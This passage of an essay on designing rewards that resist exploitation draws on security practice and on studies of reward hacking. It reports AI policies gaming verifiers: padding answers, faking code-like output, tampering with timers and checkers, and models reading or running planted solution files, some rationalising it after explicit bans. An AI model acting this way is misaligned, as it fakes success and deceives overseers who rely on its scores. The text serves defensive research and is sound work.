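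When the team trained a policy against an early version of this verifier, the policy found an exploit in the search tasks, where only the final message to the user counts. It learned to fill that message with strings that looked like increasingly complex code, and the judging model accepted these messages even though they contained no useful answer. The team added a general check on message style, and the exploit did not return in later experiments. They don't report how common the exploit was before the fix, or how many legitimate messages the new check rejected.

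In a comparison with human labels on 450 attempts, 99 percent of those the verifier accepted were correct. But the attempts came from ordinary agents, not from a policy trained against the verifier, so that figure is weak evidence about exploits that only training would produce. A designer should therefore include a short training run among the attacks and read the highest-scoring answers it produces.

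### How much do ordinary verifier errors matter?

Hardening takes effort and rejects some good work, so whether to do it depends partly on how much harm the errors would do if left alone. The best evidence that they may do little is Zhang's experiment, described earlier, in which training on a few original tests per problem worked about as well as training on many extra ones. Before collecting any data, Zhang publicly committed to treating a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points as acceptable, and the upper limit on the estimated loss was half that.

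Before training, Zhang also had the model write 16 solutions to each problem and recorded what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This audit took little compute and predicted which problems would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the problems it flagged, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1 percent on the others. Only about 48 percent of the false positives were wrong programs. The rest had other causes, such as a faulty extra test or a time limit.

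The share of false positives did not grow during training. In most cases, the untrained model already made the same mistakes. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, the 55 wrong programs that earned reward were all different. No single trick connected these errors, so training probably had little to reinforce.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied verifier errors that a policy could exploit with one simple strategy. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by naming the facts that mattered, such as the user's role. The rules cover only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which facts mattered in each. One flawed verifier checked only whether the named facts were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize extra facts,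 and the model learned to name about eight, even when only three mattered. The model's reward reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised that score to 0.87.

An audit before training had given some warning. Arunkumar and colleagues ran each verifier on prepared answers, some of them padded with irrelevant facts. The flawed verifier picked the worse of two answers 21 percent of the time and tended to err by scoring answers too high. A verifier that checked only whether the model stated the right decision picked the worse answer 50 percent of the time, but it did not teach the model to pad. Almost every attempt earned full marks from this verifier, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing. A designer therefore needs to know how often a verifier is wrong, which way it errs, and whether its scores still vary between attempts.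 Training on the flawed verifier did damage in all ten repetitions with other models and settings, though the amount varied widely.

The results of the two experiments are compatible if the main danger is a single behavior that earns undeserved reward on many tasks. Tampering with KernelBench's timer, for example, would work on every task, whereas a missing test for one function rewards only a few wrong programs. Designers should therefore first harden the parts that many tasks share, such as the program that runs the tests, the timer, the code that extracts the final answer and the instructions to an AI judge. Repairs to these parts also protect the most tasks. However, both experiments used small models and short runs.

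Whether a repair is worthwhile also depends on how much good work it rejects. Suppose 2 percent of a policy's attempts are hacks, and these succeed as often as the unaided attacks in the Terminal Bench experiments. The loop by Zhong and colleagues would lower the share of rewards that go to hacks from 1.0 to 0.5 percent, but honest attempts would earn 14 percent fewer rewards. With the rates Zeng and colleagues measured for Opus 5, the share would fall from 1.5 to 0.3 percent, and honest attempts would lose only 2 percent of their rewards. The second version is clearly worth using, but the first makes sense only if the designer expects hacks to spread during training.

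### Why this works better for rewards than for staff

A reward designer can have a model try to cheat a measure ten thousand times and then discard what it learned, which an employer can't do with an IT department. Rajan's checks on the 49 SWE-bench tasks, including three runs of the stronger attacker, cost about $14 in AI model fees. The attacker can also be the same model as the policy. Zhong and colleagues argue that a hacker from the same generation is unlikely to miss exploits that the policy would find, because the two have similar training and abilities. This is plausible at the start of training but becomes less so as the policy changes, so the designer should repeat the attacks with recent copies of the policy.

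The procedure depends on designers being able to tell an exploit from honest work. This is easiest when they can run a correct program or check against an exact answer. For essays or advice, they usually need another judge, which may share the reward's flaws, or human experts, who can't keep up with thousands of automated attacks. Designers should therefore expect to find a smaller share of the exploits in such tasks.

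Some measures cannot be repaired. One Terminal Bench task asks an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the isolated environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no change to the verifier would let it tell the two apart. The designer has to rebuild the environment or leave the task out of training.

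## Tying measures to what attackers do

Red-teaming reveals how someone could beat a measure, but the weaknesses that real attackers use matter much more than the others. Security specialists therefore weight measures by what attackers exploit and by how hard it would be for them to switch methods. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) describes the general approach as reading adversaries' playbooks and building a defense on that knowledge.

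Suppose a company has 1,000 known flaws in its software, and attackers are exploiting 40 of them. The IT department patches the 900 flaws that are easiest to fix and reports a score of 90 percent. If all 40 exploited flaws are among the 100 left, perhaps because they are in old systems that must keep running, the department has fixed none of them. A measure that counted only exploited flaws would give it 0 out of 40.

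### Finding out which flaws attackers exploit

In November 2021, CISA began publishing a list of known exploited vulnerabilities and ordered federal civilian agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date. A flaw qualifies if it has an official identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. A department responsible for patching can't edit the list, so it can't raise its score by arguing that a listed flaw doesn't matter.

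The list is always somewhat late, since a flaw appears on it only after someone has exploited it and someone else has noticed. If the list contains 30 of the company's 40 exploited flaws, a department can patch those 30, report 100 percent patched and leave the other ten open.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit each known flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security incident teams, publishes the estimates daily. A statistical model computes them from information such as whether anyone has published code that exploits the flaw.

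FIRST compared version 3 of EPSS with CVSS, a common severity score from 0 to 10, on 139,473 flaws scored on October 1, 2023. Attackers targeted 3,852 of them in the following 30 days, or about 28 in every 1,000. For every 1,000 flaws, a department that patched everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more would patch 574, including 23 of the 28 that attackers targeted. A department that patched everything with an EPSS probability of at least 10 percent would patch only 27, including 17 or 18 of the 28. EPSS therefore saves much work, but at that threshold it misses more than a third of the flaws that attackers target. Version 4 followed in March 2025.

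A company can also use the probabilities as weights. If *p*ᵢ is the probability for flaw *i*, the score is

(sum of *p*ᵢ over patched flaws) / (sum of *p*ᵢ over all flaws)

If the 40 exploited flaws each have a probability of 0.5 and the other 960 each have 0.001, the probabilities sum to 20.96. Patching the 900 easiest flaws now scores 4 percent, while patching only the 40 exploited flaws scores 95 percent.

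EPSS is trained on attacks that sensors detect, so it can underrate a flaw that attackers exploit without being detected. It also predicts whether anyone will attack a flaw anywhere, so a company still has to consider which of its own machines hold something valuable.

### What it costs attackers to change

Blocking an attack does little good if the attacker can get around the block in a minute. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked the things a defender can detect by how much trouble attackers have changing them, and called the ranking the "pyramid of pain". The table starts at the bottom of the pyramid.

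| What the defender detects | How the attacker can change it | Bianco's rating of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hash value (a fingerprint of one exact file) | Alter a single byte of the file | Trivial |
| IP address | Connect from another machine | Easy |
| Domain name | Register another name | Simple |
| Traces on the network or computer | Modify the tool so that it leaves different traces | Annoying |
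| Tool | Find or write another tool | Challenging |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn another way of working | Tough |

Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) shows how much a defense's success rate can depend on the attacker's method. It reports data from Picus Labs, which simulated attacks against companies' real defenses in the first half of 2026. One of the tools was Mimikatz, which steals login credentials from Windows computers. Defenses blocked it 94 percent of the time when it read the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. They blocked it 17 percent of the time when it read other memory locations, and only 3 percent when it read the registry, a database of Windows settings. Even the 94 percent applies to one known build of Mimikatz, and recompiling the program would change its fingerprint.

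An attacker will switch from a method that defenses block with probability *b*₁ to one they block with probability *b*₂ if

(*b*₁ − *b*₂)*V* > *c*

where *V* is the value of a successful theft and *c* is the cost of switching. If success is worth 100 hours of work to the attacker, moving from LSASS to the registry is worthwhile at any cost below 91 hours. With a tool that already does both, it costs almost nothing.

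The average of the three blocking rates is 38 percent, but an attacker who knows the rates and can find the necessary credentials in the registry can use the method that is blocked only 3 percent of the time. A company should group methods that attackers can easily swap and report the lowest blocking rate in each group. An average works better when switching is hard or attackers don't know which methods work.

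### When the attackers change instead of the defense

A measure tied to attackers can improve because the attackers have changed. *Dwell time*, for example, is the number of days between an intrusion and its discovery. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reports the median each year for the intrusions it investigates. According to its *M-Trends 2025* report, the median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024. Better defense may explain some of that drop, but changes in what attackers do may also have contributed.

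Some of it probably is, but ransomware became much more common over the same period. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment, so they announce their own intrusions. In 2020, Mandiant's median was 24 days overall, but 5 days for ransomware and 45 days for everything else. In 2024, the median was 5 days when the attackers revealed the intrusion themselves, 10 days when the victim discovered it, and 26 days when another outsider, such as the police, told the victim.

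Suppose defenders always take 60 days to find a spy, and ransomware gangs always announce themselves after 5 days. If 20 of 100 intrusions involve ransomware and the rest involve spies, the median time to discovery is 60 days. If 60 involve ransomware, the median is 5 days, although the defenders are no better at finding intruders.

Reporting separate figures for each kind of attack and each means of discovery removes much of this error. Like breach counts, these figures still leave out intrusions that nobody has found, so better monitoring can make the figures look worse.

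### MITRE's imitation attacks

Testers can keep the attackers constant by imitating them. MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, maintains ATT&CK, a catalog of techniques that real attackers use. Since 2018 it has also run the ATT&CK Evaluations, which test intrusion detection products that vendors voluntarily submit. MITRE chooses real groups of attackers, reproduces their methods step by step on a test network, and records whether and how well each product reports each step. The 2025 round was based on Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks employees and exploits cloud services, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group (MITRE, 2025).

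This should be a good measure by the standard of Bianco's pyramid, because it tests behavior rather than fingerprints. However, IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* reports that MITRE names the attackers months ahead and that vendors configure their products for that scenario. Vendors may also change the settings during the test, as long as MITRE marks the affected results. According to the article, a detection after such a change shows only that the vendor can set up the product to catch an attack it already knows about.

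*Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals* (Chelmo, 2026) describes products running in a "MITRE Mode" that customers would never use. Chelmo, who works for the security company Exabeam, also alleges, without offering evidence, that many vendors in the 2023 round had set their products to recognize a leaked version of MITRE's testing tool. If so, those products could have passed by recognizing the tool, which is much easier than recognizing attackers' methods.

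MITRE publishes raw results without scores or rankings, which lets each vendor choose what to count. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) reports that in 2023 Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100 percent by counting weaker forms of detection. After the 2024 round, Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* warned that vendors claiming 100 percent were probably showing selected results, using unrealistic settings or treating the exercise as a contest. Sophos still advertised 100 percent detection in 2025.

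The test still distinguished between products in 2025, and the inflated scores came largely from how people counted detections. Techzine put the average score at almost 100 percent and took this as a sign that the test was outdated. IT-Administrator counted only the two most informative kinds of detection and excluded those that followed a configuration change. By that count, three of the eleven products caught 89 or 90 of the 90 steps, but the median was 33 and the lowest was 10. One product reported 23 of the 28 steps in the Mustang Panda scenario and none at that standard in the Scattered Spider scenario.

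Meanwhile, the number of participating vendors fell from 30 in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, by Techzine's count. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reported that all three said they wanted to concentrate on developing their products. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, agreed that taking part used a lot of resources. He also conceded that MITRE may have made the test too hard and had let an annual planning forum with vendors lapse.

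Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which did take part in 2025, saw the withdrawals differently and called the evaluations "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of better security. But Clancy considers it a benefit that vendors upgrade their products to prepare. Customers can benefit if a vendor adds a new way to recognize credential theft to the product everyone buys, but a setting that turns every event into an alert is useful only in the test.

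MITRE had already tried to make that last trick less rewarding. In 2024 it added harmless background activity and counted both alerts and false alarms. One product produced more than a million alerts in three scenarios, according to Forrester figures cited by IT-Administrator. William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said in a CyberScoop interview republished by MITRE that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. Participation also fell the most in that round. Vendors may have left because the test had become harder to game, but it had also become more expensive and riskier for honest participants.

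The 2025 round added attacks on cloud services and gave more weight to blocking attacks and producing useful alerts. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* welcomed the changes but noted that MITRE dropped one of seven protection tests because malicious actions were too hard to tell from legitimate administration. Tests that imitate attackers therefore still need a clear definition of failure.

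In February 2026, MITRE created an advisory council for the ATT&CK program. Its members include employees of CrowdStrike and Microsoft (ExecutiveBiz, *MITRE Launches ATT&CK Advisory Council*, 2026). They know the subject well, but their employers also sell products that MITRE tests. In *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026), the Center for Threat-Informed Defense promised "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results" for the 2026 round of tests. One participant, Field Effect (2026), said it would not tune its service to the scenario, but it also advertised detections for 100 percent of attack steps in a 2024 evaluation.

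Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and others have joined PIVOT, a new rival test run by the British company SE Labs. Its testers imitate several kinds of attackers over several months. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before SE Labs publishes the results in January 2027.

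MITRE could discourage vendors from studying for the test without keeping everything secret. It could announce ten groups, then randomly choose two after vendors have submitted their products. A vendor that prepared for only two groups would have a 1 in 45 chance of picking the right pair, so it would do better to improve its detection of techniques that many groups share. Banning configuration changes during the test would also help.

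### Who the attacker is in reward design

In security, the vendor trying to get a high score and the criminal trying to break in are different parties. An AI developer may face outside attackers, a policy that exploits its own reward, or both.

The security advice applies directly to outside attackers. If a developer trains a model to refuse to write malicious software and measures how many trick requests it refuses, the requests should use methods that people actually use. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a catalog of attacks on AI systems that can serve as a starting point. A model that refuses only the exact wording of a known trick is like a security product that recognizes only one file, because users can easily rephrase a request. The developer should therefore test many versions of each trick and report the one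 that gets past the model most often.

As with dwell time, the number of harmful requests that succeed can fall for more than one reason. The model may be safer, or the most skilled attackers may have moved to another company's model. Replaying a fixed set of attacks on the old and new models separates the two explanations.

When the policy is the attacker, the closest equivalent to CISA's list is a record of exploits that earlier models used. Terminal Wrench is one such collection, with 331 environments that models can hack and 3,632 recorded exploits. A developer can save the work submitted in each exploit, run every new version of the verifier on it, and reject any version that accepts it. These tests take few resources to run and stop old loopholes from reappearing when someone rewrites the verifier.

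Bianco's ranking also helps in choosing a repair. In Countdown-Code, for example, a filter could reject the exact text of the policy's fake checker, but the policy could get around it by renaming a variable. Running the original checker from a place the policy can't write to prevents the policy from substituting any fake checker, however it is written.

Developers also have an equivalent of EPSS. The combined score in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, described earlier, predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first, and developers can estimate the score from logged attempts. This kind of forecast should work better in training than in security, where a company can't see most of the attacks criminals are preparing.

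### Planting shortcuts to see who takes them

Records of past exploits don't show how inclined a new model is to cheat. Developers can have people or AI judges read what the model did, but these readers miss some of the cheating. Developers can instead plant shortcuts, as Roth and colleagues did in text games, and have software record the cheating.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, added a folder called "admin" to each of 89 command-line tasks. It contained the correct solution and the tests, as if someone had left them there by accident. A monitoring program recorded every time an agent read or changed those files. The researchers ran five models on the tasks without a warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings. The table gives the share of runs in which the model used the planted files.

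| Model | No warning | Avoid any hack | Avoid a possible information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read "admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

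For four of the models, even a general warning roughly halved the rate of shortcuts. Gemini 3.1 Pro took more shortcuts after the same warning, and in one run its reasoning justified copying the planted solution as legitimate problem-solving. Under the most specific ban, GLM-5.2 ran the planted solution, and its reasoning then justified this on the grounds that the instruction prohibited reading the files but not running them.

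The rates after a clear ban are better evidence of cheating than the rates without a warning, which are harder to interpret. The folder's README explained that the files were for checking solutions, but its printed text did not forbid opening them. In one final report, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them, which suggests it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

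The text-game study included four kinds of shortcut across 21 games, which were a hidden answer, a planted bug, access to the opponent's private instructions, and a way to secretly add to what the opponent saw. Across twelve models, the average rate of shortcut use was 17.2 percent, ranging from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. But a model's overall rate predicts little about how often it uses any particular shortcut. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden answer but exploited the planted bugs in 28 percent of runs. GLM-5.1 read hidden answers in 10 percent of runs and its opponent's instructions in 60 percent. Some of this variation is chance. Each model had only 25 runs with planted bugs, so a rate of 35 percent has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

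Other tests also rank models differently. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues tested, GLM-5.2 took the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. All four cheated on 78 to 100 percent of ImpossibleBench tasks, but none exceeded 2 percent on another test, EvilGenie. Tests with planted shortcuts miss hacks that bypass those shortcuts, so the rates they measure are a lower limit on cheating.

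### Planted shortcuts and network decoys

Security teams have long planted decoys, such as a fake password file that no employee needs. Anyone who opens the file is probably an intruder, so an alarm on it produces few false positives. It misses intruders who never open the file.

Planted shortcuts work similarly, but honest agents are more likely to touch them because looking through folders is a normal part of a programming job. Suppose 10 percent of runs involve an agent willing to cheat, and such an agent opens the planted file 60 percent of the time. If honest agents open it in 2 percent of their runs, about 77 percent of the alarms come from agents willing to cheat. If clear labeling lowers that 2 percent to 0.1 percent, the share rises to 98.5 percent. A designer should therefore put the file somewhere the task doesn't require and say plainly that it is off limits.

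Where the file is hidden also affects the result. In the earlier study, Roth and colleagues hid the answer to a Wordle puzzle at six levels of difficulty. Two models took the answer every time when told where it was, but never when they had to search for it. A new environment with better-hidden shortcuts could therefore make a policy look more honest than it is, just as a rise in ransomware made defenders look quicker. To compare versions of a policy, a developer should keep some planted shortcuts the same and add new ones separately.

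Decoys are much harder to use during training. If the planted solution earns full marks, the policy learns to look for planted solutions. If using it is penalized, the policy may learn to avoid folders called "admin" while still taking other shortcuts. Roth and colleagues leave the use of decoys in training to future work. Until someone tests it, it is safer to use decoys only as held-out measures, on saved copies of the policy.

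### The risk of guarding only against known exploits

A developer who trains only against known exploits has the same problem as a vendor preparing for a named group of attackers. Suppose a policy uses a known exploit in 3 percent of attempts and an unknown one in another 1 percent. Blocking the known exploit reduces the measured exploit rate to zero, but the true rate falls from 4 percent to 1 percent at best. If the policy learns to use the unknown exploit wherever it used the known one, the true rate returns to 4 percent while the measured rate stays at zero.

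The warnings in the Terminal Bench experiment are some indirect evidence of this gap. When the instructions named the forbidden folder, four of the five models used the planted files in less than 5 percent of runs. When the instructions only told them to avoid hacks, the same models used the files in 12 to 25 percent of runs. Naming the exploit worked much better than the general warning, but a developer can't name an exploit that nobody has found. These were instructions to finished models, so training against exploits might generalize better or worse.

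A developer can measure this by sorting past exploits into, say, five families: editing the checker, reading the answers, tampering with the timer, writing special cases for the tests, and persuading an AI judge. The developer hardens a copy of the verifier against four families, trains a copy of the policy with it, and counts how often that policy uses the fifth. Repeating this, leaving out each family in turn, gives a rough estimate of how well the defenses work against unfamiliar exploits. The final verifier should include the defenses against all five. The estimate may be too optimistic, because an exploit that nobody has discovered may not resemble any of the five families.

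## Applying the practices together to the reward for a coding agent

Suppose a developer is training an AI agent to fix software bugs, using 1,000 bugs and a million attempts. For each bug, the agent reads a report and can run a few tests. It earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The developer wants fixes that a careful maintainer would accept. The counts and prices in this example are invented, except where a source appears beside a number.

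Of every 1,000 attempts, 400 are good fixes and 600 are bad. Of these, 380 good fixes and 120 bad ones pass the visible tests. Of those 120, 40 tamper with the tests or copy the answer from the project's history, 30 contain special cases written to match the tests, and 50 fix only part of the bug. So 24 percent of the rewarded fixes are bad.

The measured share of bad fixes among those that pass varies with the tasks and with what counts as bad. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. These rejected 19.8 percent of 11,041 fixes by leading agents that had passed the original tests. For one bug, the original test tried only a text password, so it passed 25 fixes that would have failed on a number. Rajan found a lower share, 6.9 percent, among the rewarded fixes in a public training set. Rajan counted a fix as bad only if it behaved differently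 from the correct one on a case in the bug report and an AI reviewer also judged it wrong.

### Adding the practices one at a time

Passing tests is already an outcome measure, so the developer starts by protecting it. Each row of the table keeps the checks above it.

| What the developer adds | Accepted per 1,000 attempts | Accepted fixes that are bad | Good fixes rejected | Total cost of checking |
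|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tests only | 380 good, 120 bad | 24.0% | 5.0% | $10,000 |
| An isolated verifier | 380 good, 84 bad | 18.1% | 5.0% | $15,000 |
| Hidden tests | 340 good, 34 bad | 9.1% | 15.0% | $25,000 |
| Attacks on the tests, and repairs | 372 good, 22 bad | 5.6% | 7.0% | $30,000 |
| An AI reviewer who must also approve | 335 good, 11 bad | 3.2% | 16.3% | $38,000 |
| A second opinion on the reviewer's rejections | 365 good, 13 bad | 3.4% | 8.8% | $57,000 |

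The isolated verifier uses its own copy of the tests and deletes the project's later history, which stops 36 of the 40 fixes that tamper with the tests or copy the solution from that history. The agent can't read the hidden tests, but they count towards its reward. They check for the same bug with other inputs, and catch most of the fixes that special-case the visible tests and about half of the partial fixes.

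The hidden tests also reject 40 good fixes, because a test written with one correct fix in view tends to require that fix's incidental details. Yu and colleagues found such tests for 53 of their 500 tasks and had to correct them by hand. The example's $5 per bug is based on their method, which cost $4.98 for each task whose tests it strengthened.

The developer then has a model attack the tests, replays exploits saved from earlier agents, and rewrites any test that rejects any of several good fixes. This step reduces both the share of bad fixes accepted and the share of good fixes rejected. The AI reviewer reads every fix that passes the tests. It catches half of the remaining bad fixes but wrongly rejects a tenth of the good ones.

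A stronger reviewer, which costs 40 cents per fix instead of 2, then rechecks only the 48 fixes that the first one rejected. Using the stronger reviewer on every fix that passed the tests would cost $158,000 instead of $19,000. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes similar "appeals" in mathematics, where a small language model rechecks answers that a rule-based checker has rejected.

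Whether the two reviews are worth $27,000 depends on the kind of errors they remove. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) combines a verifier's error rates into Youden's index:

J = 1 − (share of bad work accepted) − (share of good work rejected)

Gupta and Joshi explain that if errors occur at random, the speed of learning is proportional to J, and training makes the policy worse when J is negative. In the example, J is 0.893 before the reviews and 0.891 after them, so the money spent on reviews doesn't help against random errors. Random errors also seem to do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a policy's best score on unit tests was 0.892 when the verifier made both kinds of error 5 percent of the time. It was 0.896 when the verifier rejected half of the good work, and 0.878 when it accepted half of the bad work. The score fell much further, to 0.781, only when the verifier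 did both. Most of these figures come from a single run, so the small differences mean little.

Errors that a policy can trigger are much more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the word "python" made the verifier accept a wrong answer. The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct verifier. The policy did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. The developer should therefore read a sample of the 22 bad fixes that survive the tests. If they are unrelated partial fixes, the developer can postpone the reviews, but if several use the same trick, the reviews are worth the effort, provided that the trick doesn't also fool the reviewers.

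### Where the practices conflict

Hiding tests takes away information that an honest programmer would use, as the ImpossibleBench results showed, so the developer in the example leaves the original tests visible and hides only the new ones. The bug report also has to state everything the hidden tests require, or the agent loses reward for failing to guess. Rajan found 15 fixes in the training set that followed the written report more closely than the official fix did.

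Strict reward rules waste attempts on hard bugs. Suppose the agent fixes a certain bug 10 percent of the time and makes sixteen attempts. There is a 20 percent chance that no good fix earns a reward if fixes only have to pass the visible tests, which reject 5 percent of good fixes. The chance rises to 25 percent if the reviewer must also approve. When no good fix earns a reward, the policy either learns nothing from the sixteen attempts or learns from a bad fix that earned one.

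Changing the hidden tests regularly makes them harder to learn, but it also changes the scores. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent and the agent dropped from first place to fifth, although none of the agents had changed. To compare versions of the agent over time, the developer needs a fixed set of bugs with fixed tests, kept out of the reward. Whenever the hidden tests change, the developer can score the same saved fixes under both the old and the new tests to see how much of a drop comes from the tests.

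Repairs gradually reveal what the verifier checks. In one of Rajan's exploits, a security option was supposed to reject untrusted arguments, but the submitted code rejected only the two arguments in the tests. If the developer adds a third, the policy will eventually learn to reject only those three. If the test instead generates new arguments on every run, the policy has no short list to learn. Repairing tests one by one is also slow. Engineers had just spent 404 hours working on SWE-bench Pro V2, the benchmark with this exploit, and Rajan's attacker still hacked 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

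### How far to push the measure

The error rates in the table describe the agent's attempts before training. Training changes the mix of attempts, and none of the practices so far determines how much training is too much.

A common way to limit optimization is to penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model. The training program subtracts from the reward β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the policy's outputs. For a given bug, the policy that maximizes average reward minus this penalty multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

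With a pass-or-fail reward, every accepted fix gets the same multiplier. If honest fixes were originally 100 times as common as a trick, they stay that way however small β is. But if the agent can't fix the bug honestly and originally uses the trick once in 1,000 attempts, then with β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,000, and the trick ends up in 96 percent of attempts. The penalty protects best where honest success is already common. Real training may do worse than this ideal solution, because it reinforces whichever kind of success the agent finds first.

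The size of the divergence is also a poor warning sign. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a model during training on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent while its reward rose, yet the logged divergence never exceeded 0.01. If that figure is an average per token (a short piece of text), the total over a long answer would be several units, so the model may have changed more than the figure suggests. By the end of training, out of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and improved on only 4.

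### Rewards without a ceiling

The penalty can fail completely when a reward has no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for rewards whose errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the starting model gives an answer whose reward error is above *t* with probability 1/*t*³. A new policy could behave the same except that 1 percent of its answers have errors above 1,000. This raises the average reward by at least 10, at a divergence from the starting model of about 0.15. If instead one answer in 100,000 has an error above 1,000,000, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. A policy can therefore earn a very large reward with almost no penalty while its answers are no better than before.

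Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors have a light tail and are independent of quality, weakening the penalty lets quality rise without limit. The two open reward models they examined appeared to have light tails. They ran an automated search for high-scoring text and found nothing that would let a policy gain much reward at a low divergence. But policies do over-optimize reward models in practice, so they suspect that the errors are not independent of quality.

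The 2025 analysis by Majka and El-Mhamdi shows how much this dependence can matter. In their example, described earlier, large errors accompany poor work, and a lighter tail makes the expected goal fall faster. Doubling the selection threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter when k = 3 and to a sixteenth when k = 5, where the tail is lighter. A designer therefore can't conclude from a light tail alone that more pressure is safe.

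*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* offers a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors that are independent of the goal. If the measure and the goal have correlation ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. That threshold is roughly the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 percent at 0.99. Generating sixteen fixes and keeping the highest-scoring one selects the top 6 percent. This would require a correlation of 0.998, but the final reward in the bug-fixing example has a correlation of only 0.90 with true quality.

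That reward is still usable because it is a threshold. A bad fix can earn at most 1, the same as a good one, so no single error can dominate the average. If the developer also rewards speed, a single error can dominate unless that reward is capped. In the KernelBench attacks described earlier, tampering produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. With a cap of 3, that exploit would earn no more than a legitimate program that runs three times as fast, but the agent would still have an incentive to tamper whenever legitimate speedups are hard to find.

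Ceilings have a drawback when extreme results matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if all large losses received the same reward. Similarly, under a pass-or-fail reward, a fix that deletes a customer's data gets the same score as one that misspells a message. The developer should reward ordinary quality up to a ceiling but penalize severe failures much more heavily than minor ones.

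### The 2023 rule for when to stop

A designer can also stop training before the measure fails. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop if the designer knows roughly how far the proxy is from the goal. Their experiments used small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, where a computer can calculate the true reward exactly. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, optimizing the proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

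They explain this geometrically, describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting less. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. A reward is an arrow, and a policy gets more reward the further it lies in the arrow's direction. Training starts inside the solid and moves the policy along the proxy's arrow. If the goal's arrow is less than 90 degrees away, the policy also improves on the goal. But once the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and moving in this new direction may make it do worse on the goal.

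Suppose the designer believes that the angle between the proxy and the goal is at most θ. When training moves at an angle φ to the proxy's arrow, each unit of movement raises the proxy by cos φ times the initial rate. A goal within the permitted angle could start to fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as

cos φ < sin θ

The rule is therefore to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its initial rate. That threshold is half the initial rate for θ = 30 degrees and 17 percent of it for θ = 10 degrees.

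The rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of that reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops training as soon as the reward could fall for any goal within the angle, even if it would still be rising for most of them. If the designer underestimates θ, the guarantee no longer holds. The rule also requires a count of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, which is impractical for a language model.

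More recent methods track a separate score instead of estimating an angle. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) end a run after a set number of consecutive declines in an evaluation score and keep the best version. They tested this only in a simulator that mixed healthy runs with runs that hacked their reward. Simpler rules, such as stopping at a fixed point or when the training loss levelled off, either stopped 65 percent of the healthy runs or missed more than half of the hacking.

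### A stopping rule for the coding agent

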